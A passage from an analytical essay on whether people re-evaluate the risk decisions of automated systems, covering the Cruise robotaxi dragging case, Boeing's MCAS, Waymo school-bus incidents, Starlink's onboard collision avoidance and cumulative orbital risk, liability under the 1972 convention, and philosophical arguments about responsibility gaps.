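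Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program and that the television show was playing on another phone. They also argued that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by sending her out alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". Both arguments could be right. A liability sink is a person who absorbs blame for a system's output that they did not create and could hardly check. Vasquez fits that description only in part, since an operator who was watching the road could probably have stopped the car. Still, she was the only person criminally punished, even though others had made safety depend so heavily on her monitoring.

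### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash for a report that Cruise had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the first collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The robotaxi detected that collision but slowed only marginally in the fraction of a second before it hit her too.

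The vehicle then stopped, and if it had stayed there, the case would be mostly about the other driver. But according to Fortune (2024), the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. The vehicle dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and injured her severely, but she survived.

Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. Because of these errors, the car moved off when it should have made an emergency stop.

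Cruise's engineers had made the underlying risk decision before the car went out. Their rule was that the car should stay put after some collisions and get out of the way after others. This is reasonable as a general policy, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. But choosing between the two responses required information about what the car had hit and where that person or object was now. If that information was uncertain, moving was the more dangerous mistake, because driving off after hitting a person could kill them, while staying put after a minor scrape would only hold up traffic for a while.

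A human driver who felt the car hit a person would be expected to resolve any uncertainty by getting out to look before moving it. The robotaxi had nobody on board to do this, and its decision to pull over relied on the same faulty perception that had misread the impact.

Cruise's remote staff were poorly placed to prevent the injury. SAE International, which defines the standard levels of driving automation, describes remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. A remote adviser can answer a question or suggest a route, but is not standing by to brake. Even at a walking pace of 2 mph, a car covers 20 feet in about seven seconds. Within that time, a remote employee would have needed to receive the pictures, realise that someone was under the car and get a command to it. The car's own report would have misled the employee, because it described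 a side impact. Remote staff can do more once a car has stopped for good, such as calling an ambulance or keeping the car from moving again.

The crash should also have led regulators to re-evaluate whether to allow Cruise's cars on the road, but they had to know about the dragging to do so. Fortune reports that in early contacts with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. In briefings the next day, the company played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. Cruise says in its statement on Quinn Emanuel's report that its staff did not point out the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the evidence did not establish intent to deceive.

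That conclusion deserves some caution. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. He adds that Cruise did mention the pullover and the dragging in its written 30-day report to the federal road safety regulator. Cruise chose and paid for this inquiry, unlike the NTSB's work on Tempe. Still, the technical findings are easier to believe because they are unflattering to Cruise. The company later lost several of its leaders and about a quarter of its workforce.

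### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

A risk decision can also go unrevisited in much simpler automation. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which used no machine learning. It followed fixed rules, described in a presentation published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2020). Changes to the aircraft had made its nose tend to pitch up in some conditions. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) rose above a set threshold.

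Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Later in development, it extended the function to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Indonesian investigators examining the crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX found that the new limit allowed far more movement than the original safety assessment had specified, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2019).

This suggests that nobody properly reopened the assessment, since an updated document would have described the larger movement. Some engineers may still have considered the higher figure and thought that the old conclusion held. But without a record of that check in the assessment, a regulator or colleague could not dispute their reasoning.

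Boeing rated an unintended movement of the stabiliser by MCAS as "Major" in normal flight, which is below "Hazardous" and "Catastrophic" on the usual aviation scale. AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes the Indonesian report's conclusion that Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously under this rating. Judging the risk moderate early on therefore made it less likely that later work would show it to be serious.

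The rating rested on Boeing's assumption that pilots, the human reviewers in this case, would recognise the fault easily, need no special procedure and respond within three seconds. Malaysiakini reports from the Indonesian findings that pilots took about eight seconds, both on the flight that crashed and on one with the same problem the previous evening. With 0.6 degrees of movement, MCAS soon reached its limit however long the pilots took, but with 2.5 degrees it could keep pushing the nose down while they worked out what was wrong, so a slow response was more dangerous. Boeing therefore needed to re-examine its assumption about reaction time when it raised the limit.

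The pilots also lacked the knowledge they needed to re-evaluate the system's decisions. According to AirInsight, their manuals did not mention MCAS. They could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, but it could then reset and start again. A later review by the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), lists these repeated commands as a safety issue, along with how much control MCAS had over the stabiliser and its reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor. With only one sensor, MCAS could not check a false reading against a second source.

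On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 dived into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A miscalibrated sensor had triggered MCAS. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a repair company had set the sensor wrongly and that the airline's mechanics missed the error after installing it. The repair company disputed the FAA's related findings against it. The Indonesian report blamed Boeing's design, the certification process, the airline's maintenance, the pilots and the parts supplier.

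Both the airline and the FAA could have reopened the decision before the crash. The airline could have grounded the aircraft after the previous evening's flight, when the crew encountered the same fault and landed safely, but the aircraft took off the next morning with the fault unrepaired. Earlier, the FAA could have questioned the rating during certification. It had delegated more and more of that work to Boeing, and when a company certifies much of its own design, outside reviewers see mostly what the company thinks is worth showing. The Indonesian investigators recommended adequate oversight of the whole process.

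The first 737 MAX crash had made the danger clear enough for Boeing to start working on a software fix, but the model kept flying. In March 2019, another false sensor reading activated MCAS, and a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the model.

### School buses in Austin

Investigations since 2025 give a more mixed picture of human re-evaluation. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened after an empty Waymo robotaxi came upon a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and state law required traffic to stop.

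The robotaxi correctly stopped for a school bus, then prompted a remote assistance agent in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, but did not crash.

A remote agent turned the robotaxi's correct decision into a wrong one, which contradicts the simple story that a person would have caught the automation's mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered as they did, so it is too early to say whether the cause was carelessness, an unclear picture or the design of the task. Waymo had also designed the system to let the car proceed after one remote answer. People at the scene did no better. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, four of them before the robotaxi did.

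Waymo's handling of the wider problem looks more like the Tempe case. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 similar cases and had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times children were getting on and off buses. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked whether the company had done so or planned to.

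Waymo declined the district's request. CBT News, a trade publication for car dealers, reports that Waymo gave no reason but acknowledged a software flaw that made cars slow down or stop for a bus and then proceed when they should have waited. In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It says all of them were already running the corrected version by 17 November.

The incident with the remote agent happened eight weeks after that date, and another followed within two days. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in an online register of such cases. This shows that the problem persisted, but not that the fix made it worse, because the period after the fix was much longer and more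 people were looking out for violations. The recall filing mentioned no collisions. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes an inquiry that is still open.

In late 2025, Waymo decided to keep driving during school hours while it repaired the software. It had the evidence at the time, so people reviewed this risk decision and chose to keep it. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman asks what evidence should make a company suspend a service when its cars repeatedly break a traffic law. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. If a company doesn't set a criterion for suspending service in advance, each new incident can seem too small to justify stopping, even as the incidents add up.

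### A child in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the Austin incident, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in the drop-off queue and run into the road from between two stopped vehicles. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that the robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road, but was not involved in the braking.

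Waymo says its car had slowed to 6 mph when it hit the child. According to Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, the company also cites a peer-reviewed model in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the same car would have had more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed. The hazard appeared so suddenly that a person re-checking the car's decision would have been too late to help.

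However, the comparison starts when the child appears. A careful driver might have seen the queue of parents' cars, guessed that a child could step out and slowed down beforehand. The robotaxi was within the 25 mph limit, but it was about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Someone at Waymo, or the software, had made the risk decision behind its 17 mph speed before the girl left her car, and the comparison doesn't test whether that speed was sensible. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

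### What accident reports leave out

The Santa Monica case is unusual because somebody has estimated what would have happened with a human at the wheel. When automation avoids a collision altogether, there is normally no report. Suppose that a fleet without human reviewers avoids 100 crashes that people would have caused, but has 10 that a reviewer would have prevented. Investigators will write up the 10 and correctly identify a missed opportunity for re-evaluation in each. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that removing the reviewers was a mistake, although it had prevented 90 crashes overall.

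The same problem affects individual design choices. The NTSB could establish how Uber's one-second delay worked on the night Herzberg died, but not how many needless emergency stops it had prevented. Uber's fear of such stops was plausible. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking. When Uber later removed the delay, it reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and was testing on a one-mile loop.

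Investigation reports also make the neglected warning look more obvious than it was. Engineers leave thousands of assumptions unreviewed for years, and most never hurt anyone. An investigator who knows how a crash happened can identify the assumption that mattered without learning how many equally worrying ones turned out to be harmless. Investigations can therefore show how an unrevisited decision leads to harm, but not how often this happens.

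To find that rate, researchers need to compare injuries over the same distance, on similar roads, with and without human drivers. Waymo gave a figure of this kind when it announced the school bus recall, saying that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The claim is the company's own and depends on how well it matched the two groups. Even if the figure is accurate, it compares robotaxis with ordinary drivers and does not show whether the same robotaxis would be safer with a competent person reviewing some of their decisions.

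## What happens when satellites decide for themselves whether to avoid a collision?

Robotaxi companies employ people to answer occasional requests for help from their cars, but Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, faces risk decisions far too often for that. SpaceX (2026) reported to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses the network, that its satellites fired their thrusters to avoid other objects 207,152 times between December 2025 and May 2026, or about once every 76 seconds. Software on board the satellites made these decisions.

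Objects in low orbit travel at more than 7 km a second, so a collision can shatter both, and the fragments can hit other satellites. In 1978, Donald Kessler suggested that debris could multiply in this way until spaceflight became too dangerous (Pavanello, De Maria and colleagues, 2025, *CAMmary*). A bad decision about one satellite can therefore harm operators who had no part in it.

### From tracking data to a manoeuvre

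A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. Radars and other sensors track satellites and debris, and the US military keeps a catalogue of their paths. Operators add forecasts of their own satellites' paths, including planned manoeuvres. Every eight hours, a US Space Force unit compares the forecasts with the catalogue, typically for the week ahead. According to Newman and Hejduk's *Automating Maneuvers*, the unit surrounds each object with a volume of space that reflects the uncertainty about its position, then moves these volumes along the predicted paths. If two volumes touch, the operator receives a conjunction data message, which gives both objects' expected positions and speeds at the closest point and the uncertainty in each.

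The operator then estimates the probability of collision. Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions*, use a common approximation. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, it reduces to

*P* ≈ *R*² / (2*σ*²) × exp(−*d*² / (2*σ*²))

Here *R* is the combined radius of the two objects, *d* is the predicted miss distance and *σ* is the uncertainty in their relative position. Suppose two objects have a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss distance of 500 metres.

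| Uncertainty (*σ*) | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 in 54 million |
| 350 m | 1 in 6,800 |
| 5,000 m | 1 in 500,000 |

Most operators act when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, so they would move the satellite only in the middle case. With an uncertainty of 100 metres, the probability is low because the objects will almost certainly miss, whereas with 5,000 metres it is low because they could be almost anywhere. Newman and Hejduk warn that the probability alone is often not enough to judge the risk, and that a manoeuvre based on poor data can make a close approach more dangerous.

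New messages arrive about every eight hours, and the estimate usually becomes more reliable as the encounter approaches. Operators therefore like to wait, to avoid needless manoeuvres. But a late manoeuvre takes more fuel, because a small early change in speed has more time to build up into a large change in position. Ferrara and colleagues treat 24 hours before the closest approach as the standard cut-off. If the risk is still too high then, the operator plans a manoeuvre and has the new path screened for other conjunctions.

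### What the analysts do

In a traditional control centre, an analyst re-evaluates the risk each time the data changes. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta, 2026) reports that a typical satellite in low orbit may attract hundreds of messages a week. Automatic filters dismiss all but about two a week, which need a person's attention. The European Space Agency (ESA) averages roughly one avoidance manoeuvre per satellite per year, so its analysts may look at about 100 alerts for each manoeuvre.

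Satellite operators can order better tracking of the other object or ask its operator what it plans to do. They also weigh the risk of collision against the fuel a manoeuvre would use and the interruption to the satellite's work. According to NASA, operators agree by phone or email on who will move, and a manoeuvre can take several days to plan and carry out.

### How Starlink automates the decision

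Starlink satellites make many of their own collision-avoidance decisions using onboard software. SpaceX at first had no fast connection to the Space Force's screening service, so it asked the Space Force to screen a very large volume around each satellite. The resulting messages cover all nearby objects, not just those on course for a near miss, so the satellite can check a new path against them without another screening. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, describes the procedure as it stood in 2023. Four of the nine authors worked at SpaceX.

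About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its position and predicts its path 48 hours ahead. If it is drifting from its assigned place, it plans a correction. It then compares its path with the stored messages, and if the collision risk is too high, it tries other paths until one is safe enough. The plan locks twelve hours before a manoeuvre, and after that only the collision-avoidance software can change it. Some manoeuvres cause a new conjunction further ahead than the software considers, and SpaceX accepts that the satellite will have to move again.

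The software therefore re-estimates the risk far more often than an analyst would. People chose the threshold at which it acts, and SpaceX has lowered that threshold several times. Luna and colleagues report earlier values of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. In the 2026 filing it is 3 in 10 million, over 300 times stricter than the usual 1 in 10,000, with extra rules based on miss distance. At this threshold, a satellite would also move in the third case in the table above, so a strict threshold partly makes up for poor tracking. Like a needless recall in breast screening, a needless manoeuvre does little harm compared with the outcome it is meant to prevent.

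The number of manoeuvres has quadrupled in 18 months. The table combines SpaceX's latest count with earlier counts from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and Mediasat's *Китайські супутники та сміття виснажують апарати Starlink на орбіті* (2026).

| Six months to | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
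| May 2026 | 207,152 |

Some of this increase presumably comes from the stricter threshold, so the counts do not measure danger directly. In the latest period, each first-generation satellite maneuvered at a rate of about 36 times a year, and each second-generation satellite about 46 times.

Pavanello and colleagues expect human review of every conjunction to become economically and practically unsustainable soon. SpaceX has more than 11,000 satellites, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026), and if each checks its path every ten minutes, that makes about 1.6 million checks a day. Nearly all of them end with the satellite staying on course. A large company could afford to review only the manoeuvres. If an analyst spent half an hour on each one, SpaceX would need about 70 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day. But those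 analysts would never see the more dangerous error, in which the software wrongly decides that a satellite does not need to move.

Speed is the other argument for automation. SpaceX's *Stargaze*, an account of its own tracking system, describes an encounter in late 2025 in which a Starlink satellite was due to pass another operator's satellite at about 9,000 metres. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without warning, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 metres. The Starlink satellite responded within an hour of the system detecting the change. SpaceX says the response might have failed if it had needed human approval.

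That seems doubtful in this case, because about four hours probably remained and an analyst on duty could have approved a manoeuvre in minutes. Fast detection made the bigger difference. Human approval becomes an obstacle when many such cases arrive together. WFTV reports that SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months, or roughly 900 a day, that came within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre.

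### The total that no single decision covers

A threshold applies to one conjunction at a time, but an operator with many satellites takes the same small risk again and again. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 conjunctions in a year, each with a collision probability just below 1 in 100,000, and its software moves a satellite only above that level. It leaves all 10,000 alone. If the conjunctions are independent, the chance of at least one collision is

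1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 percent. This is an upper limit for that threshold, because most conjunctions that fall below a threshold are far below it. The next table gives the same limit for other thresholds and numbers of conjunctions.

| Threshold | 10,000 left alone | 100,000 left alone | 1,000,000 left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
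| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

Re-evaluating decisions one at a time, however carefully, does not reveal the fleet's total risk. An analyst who reviewed any one of the 10,000 conjunctions would probably agree that a risk below 1 in 100,000 did not justify a manoeuvre. She could review all 10,000 this way without noticing that together they gave the fleet nearly a one in ten chance of a collision.

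Someone therefore has to add up the risks and decide whether the total is acceptable. To keep the yearly chance of a collision below 1 percent, an operator that takes no action on 10,000 conjunctions a year needs a maneuver threshold of about 1 in a million per conjunction. With a million conjunctions, it needs about 1 in 100 million. A threshold that was cautious for a small fleet can become too high as the fleet grows without anyone changing it.

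SpaceX has tightened its threshold as Starlink has grown, which suggests that its staff do revisit it. Outsiders cannot easily check the result. The FCC asks how many conjunctions SpaceX identified and how many led to action, but the filing gives only the second number. It leaves out how many conjunctions the satellites left alone and the combined risk from them. SpaceX is unusual in reporting even this much, and it complains that few other operators have to. Even if every operator kept its own total risk low, the combined risk from all operators in the same orbit could be high, and no operator is responsible for it.

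The calculation assumes that the conjunctions are independent and the estimates accurate. Even if the conjunctions are dependent, the chance of at least one collision cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 10 percent here. Shared errors in the estimates are a greater concern. A solar storm can expand the upper atmosphere and slow many satellites at once, which could make thousands of predicted positions wrong. The true total could then be higher than the sum of an operator's estimates.

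### Failures and chain reactions

SpaceX reported 22 events in the latest six months in which a satellite did not reduce the collision risk as intended. It did not indicate that any ended in a collision. In 19 of the events, the predictions for the other object were too poor or arrived too late. Five of these involved newly launched satellites that had not yet been properly screened. In the other three events, the website that distributes the warnings was down.

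Better calculations by the software could not have solved most of these problems, and an analyst with the same data might have done no better. But five of the 22 events involved a single object, RBSP A, which has long booms and an elongated orbit and is hard to track. A single encounter gives a satellite no reason to treat RBSP A differently, but a person who reads all the reports can notice the pattern, then ask for better tracking or have the fleet keep further away.

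Avoidance manoeuvres may also cause some of the risk they are meant to reduce. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* that when a Starlink satellite dodges an outside object, it moves closer to its neighbour in the network, which may then have to move too. In June 2023, a small NASA satellite approached a Starlink satellite, with a collision probability of about 1 in 61,000. According to the paper's analysis, the avoidance manoeuvre set off a chain of 22 steps. In other cases, a single manoeuvre led to as many as 41 more.

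The explanation is plausible, because each satellite responds to its own most dangerous conjunction and not to the effect on the whole network. But the researchers inferred the chains from orbital data, and it is hard to prove that one manoeuvre caused the next. SpaceX says it designed the network to keep its satellites clear of one another. Its filing does not separate encounters between two Starlink satellites from the rest, so it doesn't settle the question. The ten outside objects it lists as the most frequent causes account for less than 7 percent of all manoeuvres.

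Chen and colleagues also worry about fuel, and estimate that each satellite has enough for about 350 manoeuvres. At 46 a year, a satellite would make about 230 in its planned five-year life, so the fuel is enough for now, but it would not be if the rate doubled.

### Aeolus and the missing message

In September 2019, ESA moved Aeolus, a satellite that measured winds, out of the way of a Starlink satellite after communication between the two operators failed. People often cite the encounter as an early failure of Starlink's automation, but the automated avoidance system was not active on that Starlink satellite.

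ESA and SpaceX had been in contact and at first saw no need for a manoeuvre. The estimated risk then rose. SpaceX said at the time that a fault in its paging system had kept its on-call operator from seeing the later messages. Luna and colleagues blame the lack of timely communication for ESA having to move, and note that no formal right-of-way rules exist in orbit. The SpaceX operator was responsible for reconsidering the decision but could not do so without the new estimate. ESA's analysts had that estimate, so they re-evaluated the risk and acted.

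### When both satellites can move

Debris stays on a predictable path, but another working satellite can change course in response. If two operators do not talk to each other, both may manoeuvre and steer their satellites into a collision. NASA and SpaceX have avoided this by agreeing that SpaceX will move its satellites when necessary, while NASA will announce its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and then keep to the plan.

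Hejduk and colleagues argue that such an agreement fails if both fleets manoeuvre automatically at short notice. Even if only one fleet is supposed to avoid collisions, the other might make a routine correction at the same moment. With screening every eight hours, neither fleet's operator would learn of the other's plan in time.

NASA faced this problem when it found that its Starling mission, four small satellites that plan their own manoeuvres, would fly close to Starlink. It worked with SpaceX on a faster system, which Newman and Hejduk describe. An operator submits a planned path to a central computer, which compares it with everyone else's and should return the result in less than a minute. For each close approach, either operator can then claim or refuse responsibility for moving. If one claims it, the other should stay on its announced path. If one refuses, for example because its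 satellite has no working thrusters, the other knows to act.

The designers considered having the computer assign responsibility by fixed rules, but rejected this because countries were unlikely to agree on the rules and large fleets often make their own arrangements. Rules would also give operators less information than claims do, because one operator could not be sure that the operator obliged to move had received the warning.

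For the experiment, NASA planned to lower the action threshold so that it could test the satellites on encounters that posed little danger. People with kill switches would monitor the system, and analysts would handle any serious conjunction by hand. The experiment was due to start in January 2024, but trouble with one of the four satellites delayed it by several months.

NASA later reported that Starling accepted responsibility for responding to a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre on its own. This shows that two automated fleets can coordinate without people negotiating each encounter. NASA's account describes only one manoeuvre and gives no failure rate, so it cannot show how reliable the system would be with thousands of satellites or an uncooperative operator.

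In this design, humans re-evaluate decisions at a later stage. The computer records who claimed or refused each conjunction and what happened next, and its designers planned to make the record public. A regulator could use it to find operators who habitually refuse to move, a pattern that would be hard to prove from scattered emails.

The system helps only if operators use it. SpaceX opened its screening service to outside operators for free on 25 August 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). But WFTV reports that SpaceX encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared flight paths.

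### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

Recent disputes over Starlink have concerned near misses. On 10 December 2025, a newly launched Chinese satellite passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, according to a SpaceX executive cited in Bug's *SpaceX-ov Starlink izbjegao je 300.000 sudara sa satelitima u 2025*. In its filing, SpaceX attributes three of its 22 failures to satellites from a Chinese rocket launched that day, which had entered Starlink's orbits without enough screening. Three weeks later, the company announced that it would lower more than 4,000 satellites from about 550 km to 480 km to improve safety. Chinese researchers say the near miss prompted this move.

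According to Mediasat, China has also complained to the United Nations that Starlink satellites had forced its space station to manoeuvre. SpaceX says that Chinese and Russian operators often do not share flight paths or contact details.

SpaceX also accused the Japanese company Astroscale of making an unannounced manoeuvre. Astroscale replied that it had announced the manoeuvre beforehand and had followed Japanese guidelines, according to TechRider's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025*. Both companies could be telling the truth if the announcement never reached SpaceX's software in a usable form. A shared record like Starling's would make such a dispute easier to resolve.

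### Who pays for a collision in orbit

The 1972 Liability Convention, a United Nations treaty, sets the rules for claims between countries. It holds the launching state liable, meaning a country that launches a satellite, pays for the launch or provides the launch site. If the satellite damages something on the ground or an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay even if no one was at fault. If it damages another country's satellite in orbit, the launching state pays only if the damage was the fault of that state or of people it is responsible for.

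A foreign government would therefore bring a claim over a Starlink collision against the United States, though the owner of the damaged satellite could try an American court instead. The treaty covers death, injury and damage to property, so an operator can claim little for a near miss, even if it has used fuel and lost working time. The treaty also excludes damage to the launching state's citizens and companies, who have to rely on national law.

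The treaty does not define fault, and no claims commission has ever decided what counts as fault in an orbital collision. In 2009, Iridium 33, a working American satellite, collided with Cosmos 2251, a defunct Russian one, and neither country made a claim under the treaty.

Automation could make fault harder to prove. Suppose a Starlink satellite calculates a collision probability of 2 in 10 million, stays on course and hits a foreign satellite. The software worked as designed, and its threshold was far stricter than the industry's. No employee saw the warning, so none ignored it, and the software cannot be at fault in law. The foreign government would have to show that somebody fell below a required standard, but Hejduk and colleagues point out that operators have no standard risk levels for close approaches between working satellites and don't even have to register their contact details.

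The opposing view is that fault lies in earlier decisions. People chose the threshold, decided which tracking data the software should rely on and determined how closely to monitor its failures. The treaty refers to the fault of persons and does not limit this to people who acted in the last few hours. If a satellite collided with an object that the avoidance software had already failed to handle five times in six months, a claimant could ask who had read the reports and what they had done about them. An operator that manoeuvred without telling anyone might be at fault even if its satellite flew as planned.

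The second view seems the better guide to where a claimant should look for fault, but there will not be fault in every case. In the example with a probability of 2 in 10 million, the engineers may have done everything that could reasonably be asked of them. The collision would then be residual risk, and the foreign operator would face a liability gap. The same would be true if a careful analyst had studied the warning and made the same choice, so the gap comes from the treaty's fault requirement more than from automation. Liability on land follows different rules, and moral blame is a separate question.

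Automation has a greater effect on what a claimant can prove. An analyst can explain why she left a satellite on course, but the reasons for an automated decision are in software and logs that the operator controls. If the operator keeps those logs and has to disclose them, they could be better evidence than an analyst's memory. Without them, a claimant may be unable to tell whether the decision was reasonable or resulted from a defect.

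The treaty would be harder to apply to cumulative risk. A claimant might accept that each of 10,000 decisions was reasonable but argue that the operator was at fault for running a fleet with a 9.5 percent chance of a collision. The operator could reply that no rule limits the total risk. That reply would be weaker if the operator's own engineers had calculated the total and it had kept the fleet running, so its lawyers would have a reason not to ask for the calculation.

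## Is anyone morally responsible when nobody revisited the decision?

A country can owe compensation for damage caused by a falling satellite even if nobody made a mistake. Blame is different because a person has to deserve it. If an automated system injures someone and nobody involved deserves blame, there is a responsibility gap. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist and whether they would be bad.

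### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the way people usually assign responsibility for a machine, which is to whoever has control over it. If a candle burns normally and sets the house on fire, its owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, which gives her control over it and therefore responsibility for it.

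A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses these records to choose a route. The rover then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth never told it to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the choice of route depended on data the rover had gathered on Mars.

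The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it, and knew or should have known that it could happen.
2. A machine cannot deserve blame.
3. When a learning system causes harm, there may be no person who had enough control and enough knowledge.
4. Therefore, some of these harms leave nobody who deserves blame.

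Philosophers call the two requirements in the first premise the control condition and the knowledge condition, and trace both to Aristotle. The premise includes the words "should have known" because ignorance does not excuse someone who took too little care to find out whether her actions would do harm, as Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) stress in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*.

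Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives the fullest defence of the second premise. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. He argues that the programmers are not responsible, because they could not predict or control its decision, and neither is the commanding officer, who did not choose the target. Blaming the aircraft would make sense only if people could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but do not understand enough to deserve punishment.

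Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. This conclusion does not carry over to driverless cars, because few people think road travel is acceptable only if someone is to blame for every death. Even in war, Sparrow accepts that the occasional accident may be nobody's fault, and he objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

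Sparrow's argument also concerns machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values. He thinks a weapon that is merely unpredictable may be close enough to long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. A robotaxi that misclassifies a person as a plastic bag seems more like the stray shell. On Sparrow's account, then, present-day vehicles may leave no gap in responsibility, because the company that deployed them accepted the risk.

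### What the reviewer contributed

Matthias considers having a human expert check each decision, but rejects this "trivial solution" because if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without an experienced pathologist. But software can be useful even when an expert is available, as it was in the Swedish breast-screening trial, where it worked alongside a radiologist. His argument is stronger for machines that act too fast for a supervisor or have better information than the supervisor does. In other cases, somebody chooses to do without the reviewer, often to save money, and can be held responsible for that choice.

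In a hypothetical case, a city hires a company to run driverless shuttle buses, each with an attendant who can press a stop button. The software learns from the fleet's journeys, and every night the company automatically installs an updated version. After a year, the company removes the attendants with the city's approval.

On one street, residents leave rubbish bags at the kerb on Thursdays. After months of braking for the bags, the shuttle's software has learned that low, dark shapes there do not move, and it no longer slows down for them. One Thursday evening, a man crouches among the bags to pick up his keys and then steps back into the road. The shuttle hits him and breaks his leg.

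An attendant might have recognised him as a person a few seconds earlier. She would then have had both the knowledge and the means to act on it, and if she had watched him and done nothing, she would probably have deserved blame. Without her, the knowledge and the means to act are divided among different people.

| Person | Could control | Knew |
|---|---|---|
| Attendant, if still on board | Whether the shuttle stopped | That the shape was a man |
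| Engineers | How the software learned | That it could learn something wrong, but not what it had learned on this street |
| Fleet manager | Whether attendants rode along | How often attendants had pressed the button |
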